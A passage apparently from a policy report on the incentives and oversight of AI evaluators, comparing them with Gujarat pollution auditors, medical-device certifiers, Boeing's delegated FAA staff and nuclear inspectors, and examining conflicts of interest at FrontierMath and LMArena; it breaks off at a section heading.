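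They tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. Two years may also have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who checked them. And pollution is easier to check than most of what AI evaluators do, because a college technician can take a second sample from the same pipe. METR's judgement about a confidential document can't be rechecked that way.

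### When does honesty pay?

A simple calculation shows how often someone would have to check an evaluator, and how much the evaluator would need to have at stake. Suppose a false report gains an evaluator an amount *g*, a back-check occurs with probability *q*, and exposure costs the evaluator *L*. The evaluator gets *g* for certain and loses *L* with probability *q*, so the expected profit from lying is *g* − *qL*. Honesty pays when

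*qL* > *g*, or equivalently *L* > *g*/*q*.

If a false report gains the evaluator $50,000 and the chance of a back-check is 10%, exposure must cost the evaluator more than $500,000 for lying to be unprofitable. If exposure cost $400,000, lying would still earn it an average of $10,000.

The loss needed to deter cheating is often higher, because a back-check can miss a false report. If back-checks catch only half of them, the chance of being caught in the example falls to 5% and the required loss doubles to $1 million. A penalty that an evaluator can suffer only once, such as losing its accreditation, is also a weaker deterrent to repeated cheating. An evaluator that issued ten false reports would gain $500,000 and have a 65% chance of at least one back-check, so the loss would have to exceed about $768,000.

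A small non-profit may not have $500,000 to lose. If it can lose at most $200,000, the only ways to deter false reports are to check more than a quarter of its reports or to reduce what it could gain from a false one. This is a good reason to prefer frequent checks to very large fines, especially since the threat of fines may make evaluators defensively cautious, as seen in credit ratings.

The Gujarat rules changed all three quantities. Auditors gained less from lying because a plant could no longer reward them by hiring them again. The chance of a back-check rose from roughly zero to 20%. Auditors also had more to lose, since they could miss out on higher fees and future work in the scheme. Good pay alone would probably have achieved little, because raising *L* doesn't deter lying if *q* is zero. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages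 reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

The formula assumes that evaluators lie deliberately after weighing the risks, but most AI evaluators probably don't. A more common problem may be an honest researcher who has worked with a developer for months and gives it the benefit of the doubt on unclear results. Fear of exposure won't stop people who don't realise they are doing this. Back-checks would still help, because over many results they could reveal that an evaluator's errors consistently favour its clients.

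### Who pays AI evaluators?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Most of their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

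The comparison with chance doesn't mean much, since funders don't award grants at random and a young, specialised field would have few funders anyway. The count of evaluations is also hard to interpret, because developers write the system cards and decide which evaluations to cite, and a quick benchmark run counts as much as a long investigation. The map also omits any funding that evaluators and their funders don't disclose, so the true number of financial ties may be higher.

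The finding about internal tests is the most important because a developer that tests its own model can decide what to test and publish, so it doesn't need to shop for a lenient evaluator. New laws may increase the share of outside work but may still let developers choose who does it. Under an Illinois law described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), large developers must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, much as companies hire their financial auditors.

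### Fees, free computing, donations and access

An evaluator can depend on a developer in several ways, and some are easier to remedy than others.

Fees are the most obvious financial tie between an evaluator and a developer. Epoch AI's *Support us* page, for example, lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including work on FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI also receives grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving, and an organisation with plenty of other income can afford to lose a client. The same fee would matter far more to a small business with two customers, so readers need to know what share of an evaluator's income comes from a developer.

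Free computing ties an evaluator to developers less strongly. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has used free model access and computing credits from them. Running a large model thousands of times is expensive, so an evaluator that lost its credits might have to run fewer tests, though a donor could pay for the computing instead.

Donations avoid a direct financial link to the developer but may create an indirect one. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another prominent donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and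 some of it could go to organisations that assess Anthropic.

It is hard to say which results such donors would prefer, if any. A donor with shares in a developer profits when its models do well, but someone who gives millions to AI safety presumably wants to hear about dangers. There is no evidence that any of these donors has influenced a result. A more practical worry is that an evaluator that relies on one main donor may have no other source of money if it offends that donor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that annual revenue at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by spending its reserves. Large grants often cover several years, so one year of low revenue looks worse than it is, but few organisations could survive many such years.

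Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is the hardest kind to remove, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment as voluntary, with only a few developers taking part, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) warned that tighter security would make access even harder to get. An evaluator could refuse every fee and donation and still worry about being denied early access to the next model. Continued access is therefore part of *g* in the deterrence calculation, even though no money changes hands.

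AI also differs from credit ratings and pollution in that developers don't always want a clean result. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings can serve developers, since a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also impressive. A developer could give more access to evaluators whose warnings make good publicity. A harsh result from an evaluator with a conflict of interest therefore can't be assumed honest, and back-checks have to look for false alarms as well as false clearances.

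### Pooled funds and government money

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to switch to assessing another developer after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

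Like the Gujarat scheme, this takes both the choice of evaluator and the payment away from the assessed party. The proposal mentions having a second person check important work, but it has no routine back-checks. That is a serious omission, because an evaluator with a guaranteed fee and no checks could do as little as possible. The fund could fix this by setting aside part of its money to repeat a random sample of evaluations.

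Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the fund's initial money. This would be quick, but a developer that disliked the fund's choices could threaten to leave. The PCAOB's compulsory fees on listed companies are a better model, since a company can't stop paying after a bad inspection.

Governments could pay from taxes instead. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes between evaluations that governments develop themselves, those they develop with contractors and those they support through grants, so officials don't have to do publicly funded testing themselves. A government can also give its evaluators a legal right of access, which a voluntary fund can't. The drawback is political pressure. A government may want its country's developers to look good, and ministers can cut the budget of an office that embarrasses them.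 A compulsory levy doesn't fully prevent this pressure either, as the PCAOB's budget cut showed, because somebody still has to approve the spending.

A compulsory pool seems the better choice for routine evaluations, because no single developer or minister could easily punish an unwelcome result. Government testers are better suited to work that requires classified information, such as some weapons-related tests. Either arrangement would need a legal right of access, or at least developers' agreement to admit whichever evaluator the fund selected.

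AI evaluators would be harder to assign at random than auditors in Gujarat, where dozens of firms did much the same job. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports only a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and a fund could not sensibly send experts on deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. It could instead assign evaluators at random within each speciality. If a speciality had only one competent evaluator, the fund would have to rely more on back-checks, perhaps by academics who could repeat part of the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which probably applies to evaluators working inside a developer.

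## How are inspectors and certifiers checked in safety-critical industries?

An evaluator that works inside a company for years gets to know it well but may start to sympathise with it. Safety-critical industries have had this problem for decades. Medical device makers choose their own certifiers, Boeing employs some of the people who approve its aircraft, and American nuclear inspectors have offices at the plants they inspect. Other organisations check these inspectors and certifiers, with mixed results.

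### The accreditation chain

Suppose a company wants to sell a new bicycle helmet. A laboratory drops the helmet onto an anvil and measures the impact, and a certifier uses the results to decide whether the design meets a safety standard. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial. Foreign accreditation bodies, in turn, check UKAS.

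An international standard covers each of these organisations:

| Standard | Who follows it | Impartiality | Complaints and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | They must keep looking for threats to their impartiality and remove or reduce them | Someone who did not do the original work must decide a complaint or approve the decision. There is no separate appeal procedure |
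| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | They can't design, make or sell the products they certify, or advise clients on them | Someone who took no part in the certification must decide a complaint or appeal, or approve the decision |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | They can't do the testing or certifying that they accredit, or sell advice on it | They must have a procedure for complaints, and another for appeals against their decisions |

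Under the standards, a product certifier can't let the person who evaluated a product decide whether to certify it. Certifiers must also consult a balanced group of interested parties about their impartiality, and if managers ignore the group's advice, the group can go directly to the authorities or the accreditation body. Companies that certify management systems, including AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, follow a separate standard with similar rules.

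Accreditation bodies around the world check each other, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards, through regional groups such as the Inter-American Accreditation Cooperation (IAAC). According to IAAC's *Peer Evaluators*, evaluators read an accreditation body's documents, watch its staff assess a laboratory or certifier on site, and examine how it reaches decisions. IAAC's *International Recognition* explains that outsiders also evaluate the regional groups every four years.

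The members have good reason to be strict with one another. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, signatories to the international agreements must recognise certificates and test results from organisations that other signatories have accredited. A careless accreditation body in one country could therefore let bad products into many others. But the members also have a reason to keep problems quiet, because a public scandal would damage the whole scheme.

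If the helmet fails, its maker can appeal to the certifier. If the maker thinks the certifier broke the rules, it can also complain to UKAS, which can investigate the certifier but won't normally retest the helmet. A laboratory that loses its accreditation can appeal to the accreditation body, whose rules determine whether the loss takes effect before the appeal is decided.

EU law also allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which can't operate for profit or compete with the organisations it accredits. Laboratories and certifiers therefore can't choose a more lenient accreditor in their own country, as they might in the United States, where several accreditation bodies compete. Member states must provide a way to appeal against accreditation decisions, including in court where appropriate.

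Accreditation would be harder to apply to AI evaluators. At a helmet-testing laboratory, an assessor can watch a technician run a drop test and check the procedure against a written method that every laboratory uses. AI evaluators have no such method for deciding whether a model is hiding its abilities. An accreditation body could still check an evaluator's records and finances, but it would learn little about whether the tests work.

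### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. In the EU, the manufacturer hires a certifier, called a notified body, to assess such products before they go on sale, and no government office approves them. PIP had hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

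TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of industrial silicone beforehand. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world already had the implants. PIP went bankrupt, so women sought compensation from its certifier.

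One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the certifier's duties had been. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.

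This duty was limited in practice, because a certifier that announces its visits and never examines the accounts is unlikely to find evidence of fraud that would require it to act. Inspecting less therefore reduced its obligations. The Court was applying existing law, and TÜV Rheinland could fairly say that PIP had deceived it too. But a certifier does little to protect patients if it can only detect faults that manufacturers don't hide.

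The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients but, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, it left national law to determine when patients could sue. National courts gave different answers. A French commercial court had already found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015, France's highest court revived the case in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 but decided in another case in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a notified body. Lawsuits can compensate people, but they are a slow way to find out whether a certifier did its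 job.

EU lawmakers had meanwhile replaced the old rules with the Medical Devices Regulation, which took full effect in 2021. It made several changes to how notified bodies work and who watches them:

- They must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, and test samples of its products.
- As a general rule, a lead auditor can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
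- Experts from the European Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing a company that wants to become a notified body.
- The national authority must check each notified body every year and reassess it fully every few years.

Anyone can also tell the Commission that a notified body may no longer be competent. The national authority can investigate first, but if the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's designation itself. The body can keep issuing certificates until its designation is suspended or withdrawn. A manufacturer that fails an assessment can appeal under the notified body's own procedure, but it can't sell the device during the appeal.

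The new regime fixed the most obvious weaknesses but created a shortage. When it took effect, the number of qualified notified bodies was less than half what it had been under the old rules. Manufacturers faced long waits, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems. Strict supervision of AI evaluators could cause a similar shortage, since there are far fewer of them to begin with.

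### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

In American aviation, some of the people who certify aircraft work for the manufacturer, whereas TÜV Rheinland was a separate company from PIP. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated this work for more than 50 years, because it has limited staff and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Under the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of Boeing employees acts for the FAA in checking whether an aircraft meets the rules.

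The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, flight control software that could repeatedly push the nose down if a single sensor was faulty.

The FAA intended to delegate only routine, low-risk matters and to review new or safety-critical designs itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA originally delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is highly critical of both Boeing and the FAA, but these figures come from the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

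Boeing surveyed more than 520 of its ODA staff that same month. 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. Some blamed heavy workloads and tight schedules, while others mentioned the confusion of representing the FAA while also serving as one of Boeing's own experts. When the committee asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% of the staff understood how to report pressure, but this doesn't show that they felt safe doing so.

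The survey measured how people felt, but someone under pressure may still make the right decision. In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million against Boeing, partly because at least four managers had pressured or interfered with ODA staff at its South Carolina factory, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). American Machinist reports that the FAA found the staff had still made sure the aircraft were fit to fly before approving them.

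Pressure was only part of the problem with the MAX. The House committee found several cases in which Boeing's representatives had not passed important safety information to the FAA because no rule required it, though some had raised their concerns inside Boeing. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so a review that checked only compliance with that process would have found little wrong. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

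### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020 the US Congress gave the FAA more control over Boeing's ODA staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the FAA must approve each new member of the unit and can withdraw its approval at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. An employee who loses approval can appeal to the FAA but not to a court, and the law doesn't specify whether they can keep doing the work during the appeal.

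The law also prohibits Boeing's supervisors from interfering with ODA staff, and those who do can be fined. Under the U.S. Code, interference includes harassment, threats, and giving staff other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. Staff must report interference to an office at Boeing, so the company investigates complaints about its own managers before the FAA hears of them. The office then passes the results to the FAA.

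Congress also ordered an expert review. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, drew on more than 250 interviews and appeared in February 2024. The report found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish ODA staff through their pay or by ranking them higher on the list for temporary layoffs, and employees who have to reject an aircraft may worry more about their pay than about a manager's anger.

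Interference continued despite the rules. The FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who was an ODA member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the plane did not comply with the standards. The rules may have helped the FAA discover and punish this, but they did not change Boeing's reasons for wanting quick approval.

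The FAA has since run something close to a back-check. After the crashes, it had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and later for the 787. These certificates confirm that each finished plane is safe to fly. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of them again, with the two alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that production quality findings over eight months were comparable whoever issued the certificates, so it returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026.

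This is better evidence than a review of Boeing's procedures would have been. It isn't conclusive, because Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results and had a strong reason to be careful. Boeing and the FAA also inspected different aircraft, so the comparison would not have revealed a fault that both tended to miss. And it covered finished aircraft, but the fatal fault in the MAX was in the design. An AI developer that tested its own models could take part in a similar trial, preferably with an outside evaluator repeating some of the same tests without telling the developer which ones.

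### Why a separate agency investigates accidents

After a crash, investigators may have to conclude that the regulator was partly to blame. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as an independent agency inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator, the FAA. The board relied on the department for funding and administrative support. According to *National Transportation Safety Board*, an encyclopedia entry, people came to see the need for a completely separate agency, and a 1975 law ended the board's remaining ties to the department.

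Because the NTSB is independent of the FAA, it can criticize the agency more freely than an FAA investigator could, and it has done so. After a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the NTSB blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, combined with ineffective FAA inspections and audits (Michigan Public, 2025).

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, which the FAA can reject. It cannot fine anyone or change the rules. It therefore has no past approvals to defend and no aircraft programme to keep on schedule. It depends on the companies involved for expertise, so their engineers help gather the facts, but the board's staff write the analysis.

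A party to the investigation, or anyone else with a direct interest in it, can petition the board to reconsider its findings. The rule, which FindLaw reproduces, allows petitions only if they present new evidence or show that the findings are wrong. Mondaq's *Greasing the Wheels of Safety* explains that the board now has to accept petitions even from parties that did not propose findings during the investigation. The board itself decides whether to change its findings.

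Accident investigators sometimes change their findings when new evidence appears. In 1989 a cargo door tore off a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Hawaii, and nine passengers died. The NTSB first concluded that the door had been improperly latched. The US Navy then recovered the door from the seabed, and in 1992 the board issued a new report that blamed a faulty switch or wiring. The board changed its conclusion because of new physical evidence rather than a better argument about the old evidence, which supports Justice Kennedy's view that another test is often more useful than more questions.

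A petitioner who loses before the NTSB can't appeal to a court. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), a federal appeals court held that it couldn't review the board's report or its refusal to reconsider, because neither had legal consequences. Similarly, courts can review a punishment that results from an audit inspection but not a criticism. The lack of court review is easier to justify for the NTSB because its report can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. An AI evaluator's report has no such protection, and a developer could lose many customers over an unfavorable one.

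### Nuclear inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two full-time resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. The operator must give them office space and immediate access, and its employees aren't allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Similar rules would probably have made it harder for PIP, the French breast implant maker, to hide its use of unapproved silicone for ten years.

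The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site because someone who spends every day at a plant may become friends with the people who run it. It also bars them from owning shares in the companies they inspect, and specialists from its regional offices make separate inspections. An inspector needs a good part of the seven years to learn how a particular plant works. Embedded AI evaluators would probably need a much shorter limit, since a developer's models and methods change within months.

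When inspectors find a problem, the NRC usually grades it by how much it raised the chance of damage to the reactor core:

| Grade | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | More than 100 in a million |

Suppose a broken backup pump raises a plant's chance of core damage by 20 in a million per year. If the pump was broken for three months, the increase is a quarter of that, or 5 in a million, and the finding is white. If the operator can show that the pump failed only two weeks before anyone noticed, the increase is about 0.8 in a million and the finding is green. The grade affects how many extra inspections the plant gets, so operators have good reason to argue about such details.

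If the NRC expects the finding to be worse than green, it first sends the operator a preliminary grade. The operator can respond in writing or at a meeting, and the NRC then issues a final grade. The operator has 30 days to appeal, but only on limited grounds, such as that the NRC departed from its own guidance or overlooked information it had received. NRC officials decide the appeal, and the grade normally stands in the meantime. Most of the useful argument therefore takes place before the grade is final, when the NRC can still change it without reversing a decision.

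The NRC's own staff can challenge its decisions too. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to endorse it and attach the reasons. After a decision, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, including someone chosen from the employee's suggestions, then examines the issue and advises a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal that decision to the NRC's top staff official.

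Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013 to argue that the NRC should not let the plant run until its owner had shown that it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults nearby. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. The plant stayed open throughout. Peck may have been wrong, but he got a written answer on the technical question, and outsiders could eventually read both sides. The Boeing representatives who raised concerns about the MAX inside the company had no equivalent procedure for reaching the FAA.

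Even with full-time inspectors and unrestricted access, the NRC has made serious mistakes when its managers were reluctant to act. In 2001 its staff suspected that parts of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were cracking, and they drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the owner's financial losses.

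### When foreign regulators review a regulator

Nuclear regulators also invite their foreign counterparts to review them, through a service run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A team of experienced regulators spends about two weeks comparing the host's laws and practices with IAEA standards. It can't overrule the host, but it makes recommendations and usually returns a few years later to see what the host has done about them. EU members must arrange such a review at least once every ten years, but most other countries can choose whether to have one.

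An IAEA team that visited Japan in 2007 judged the country's nuclear regulator to be effectively independent, although it belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team suggested only that the law could make this independence clearer. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. In 2012, Japan replaced the regulator with a new agency outside the ministry.

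The 2007 team's job included assessing independence, but not predicting a tsunami. A two-week visit can't reveal much about how officials behave when a powerful company objects, and visiting regulators have diplomatic reasons to be polite to their hosts.

Governments can weaken a regulator even if it passes its peer reviews. In June 2025 President Donald Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, who said he was given no cause. The firing did not change the NRC's technical procedures for appeals and dissent, but it gave the people in charge of them a new reason to consider what the White House wanted.

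### Who challenges a false clearance?

These systems have a good deal in common. The first person to hear a dispute usually works for the organisation that made the decision but took no part in it. Most findings also stand during a challenge:

| Decision | Who may challenge it | Who decides | Does it stand meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accreditation | The laboratory or certifier | The accreditation body, and sometimes a court | Depends on the body's rules |
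| Refusal to certify a medical device | The manufacturer | The notified body | Yes |
| Designation of a notified body | Anyone can report a concern | The national authority, then the European Commission | Yes |
| Loss of FAA approval by a Boeing employee | The employee | The FAA | The law doesn't specify |
| Cause of an accident | A party or someone with a direct interest | The NTSB | Yes |
| Grade of a nuclear safety finding | The operator | The NRC | Normally yes |
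| NRC decision that an employee disputes | The employee | A senior NRC manager, then the top staff official | Normally yes |

Leaving a finding in force during an appeal makes sense when delay could be dangerous. In audit regulation, by contrast, an appeal to the SEC usually keeps a disputed criticism out of the published report. When AI evaluators warn of a serious danger, they should probably follow the safety regulators and leave the warning in force during an appeal, provided they also publish that the developer disputes it.

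AI evaluators lack some basics that these inspectors rely on. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from finance to health care and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information, and nearly all had specific standards to audit against. An appeal is much easier to decide when both sides agree on what the evaluator should have done and the reviewer can see what it did.

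The most serious weakness of appeals is that they mainly correct wrongful failures, because a manufacturer won't challenge an inspection that it passed but should have failed. The breast implant maker PIP had no reason to appeal its certificate, nor did Boeing when the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The patients and passengers had the strongest interest in a challenge, but they didn't know anything was wrong. American law lets anyone petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take action against a nuclear plant, though the commission rarely does what petitioners ask.

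The people who helped produce a false clearance are the most likely to recognise it. Some of Boeing's representatives had concerns about the MAX, and NRC staff had wanted to shut Davis-Besse earlier. An AI evaluator could let its researchers attach a signed or anonymous dissent to a report before publication, and let them take serious concerns to someone outside the organisation. This would cost much less than an appeals panel, and it could work even when the developer is happy with the result.

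## What happens when an evaluator also builds or sells AI systems?

A researcher will find it harder to dissent from a report if their employer makes money from its conclusion. Some evaluators sell AI systems or training data. Others sell tools to fix the faults their evaluations find, and a few are partly owned by a developer. These ties can indicate where to look for errors, though they don't make a result wrong.

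### Five ties and the errors they could cause

| What the evaluator does | How this could bias a result | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grades its own product | It picks tasks, settings or tools that suit the product | Its own product |
| Grades a rival's product | It gets less out of the rival's model, or looks harder for faults | Its own product, by comparison |
| Sells services to the companies it ranks | It gives customers extra help, or hesitates to publish bad news about them | Its customers |
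| Sells a remedy for the faults it finds | It exaggerates the faults, or looks mainly for those its product can fix | The evaluator |
| Belongs partly to a developer, or has staff who hope to work for one | It goes easy on that developer and perhaps hard on others | The developer |

Most of this can happen without anyone falsifying a number. OpenAI reported scores for several of its models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified using 477 of the 500 problems. Anthropic usually ran the whole set on its own models but changed the tools, the reasoning settings and the number of trials between models. Averaging 25 trials instead of five only makes a score steadier, but letting a model reason for longer can raise it. The changes may have had innocent causes, such as runs that failed in the rush before a launch, but a reader comparing the two companies' scores still couldn't tell how much of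 the gap came from the settings.

An evaluator that also builds or sells AI systems has an opportunity for bias. To prove that a result was biased, someone has to show that it would have been different without this conflict of interest. That usually requires a comparison, and few evaluators have made one possible.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on it, up from a previous best of 2.0%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to a forum post that The Decoder reported on, the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement.

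According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically.

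Epoch said in its defence that good benchmarks are expensive and that it had approached several potential funders. It also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that raised the complaint, urged Epoch to get this agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, so this score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

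Epoch AI's best response was to withhold some solutions from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models had learned from the solutions OpenAI could see, they should do worse on the problems with withheld solutions. The results below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which refers to the hardest group of problems.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
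|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from this hidden set. Cheating would produce higher scores on the problems OpenAI had seen, and that pattern appears only on the easier problems. Epoch found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps between seen and unseen problems was statistically significant.

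This is good evidence against large-scale cheating, but it can't exclude a modest advantage. OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 of the 290 easier problems. By a rough calculation, its true advantage on the others could be from minus 5 to plus 25 percentage points. The hidden Tier 4 problems may also be easier than the other Tier 4 problems, which could mask an advantage. Epoch could check by comparing the score gap between the two groups of problems for OpenAI's models with the same gap for other developers' models, since those developers have seen neither group of solutions.

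In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These errors were the benchmark's worst known fault, and they had no obvious connection with cheating. OpenAI's ownership may still have mattered, because Epoch couldn't let outsiders check most of the answers without the consent of OpenAI, its sponsor.

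### LMArena

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that LMArena had let a few developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the rating they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. This resembles rating shopping, except that the developer takes many products to one rater.

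Suppose Meta had submitted 27 identical models, and chance typically shifted each rating by about 10 points in either direction. The highest of the 27 ratings would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so a developer also learns which style voters like. In April 2025 Meta advertised the second-place ranking of an "experimental" Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

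Large developers also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with publicly available weights received under 30% combined. In one experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate by up to 112% in relative terms. LMArena objected that the experiment used a separate automated benchmark instead of the site's human votes. This is a reasonable criticism of the figure, but it doesn't show that the data is useless.

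LMArena also replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to show scores for models nobody could use. It said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was customised. The point about unreleased models is fair, but LMArena could publish how many versions a developer had tried without publishing their scores. Readers could then be more suspicious of a score that was the best of 27 than of one that was the best of two.

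Several of the critics had a conflict of interest too, because they worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. But LMArena did not deny that the private testing took place, so the main dispute was whether the testing was unfair and how much it changed the rankings.

Most of these practices came before LMArena had anything to sell, so selling services can't explain them. LMArena became a company in April 2025, and in September it launched a paid service that evaluates models for developers and other businesses. By January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion, and its sales were running at more than $30 million a year. LMArena already needed developers to supply models when it was a research project. Now a developer that dislikes its ranking may also be a paying customer, so there is more reason to watch for favours than when Singh and colleagues did their study.

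### Scale AI and Cognition

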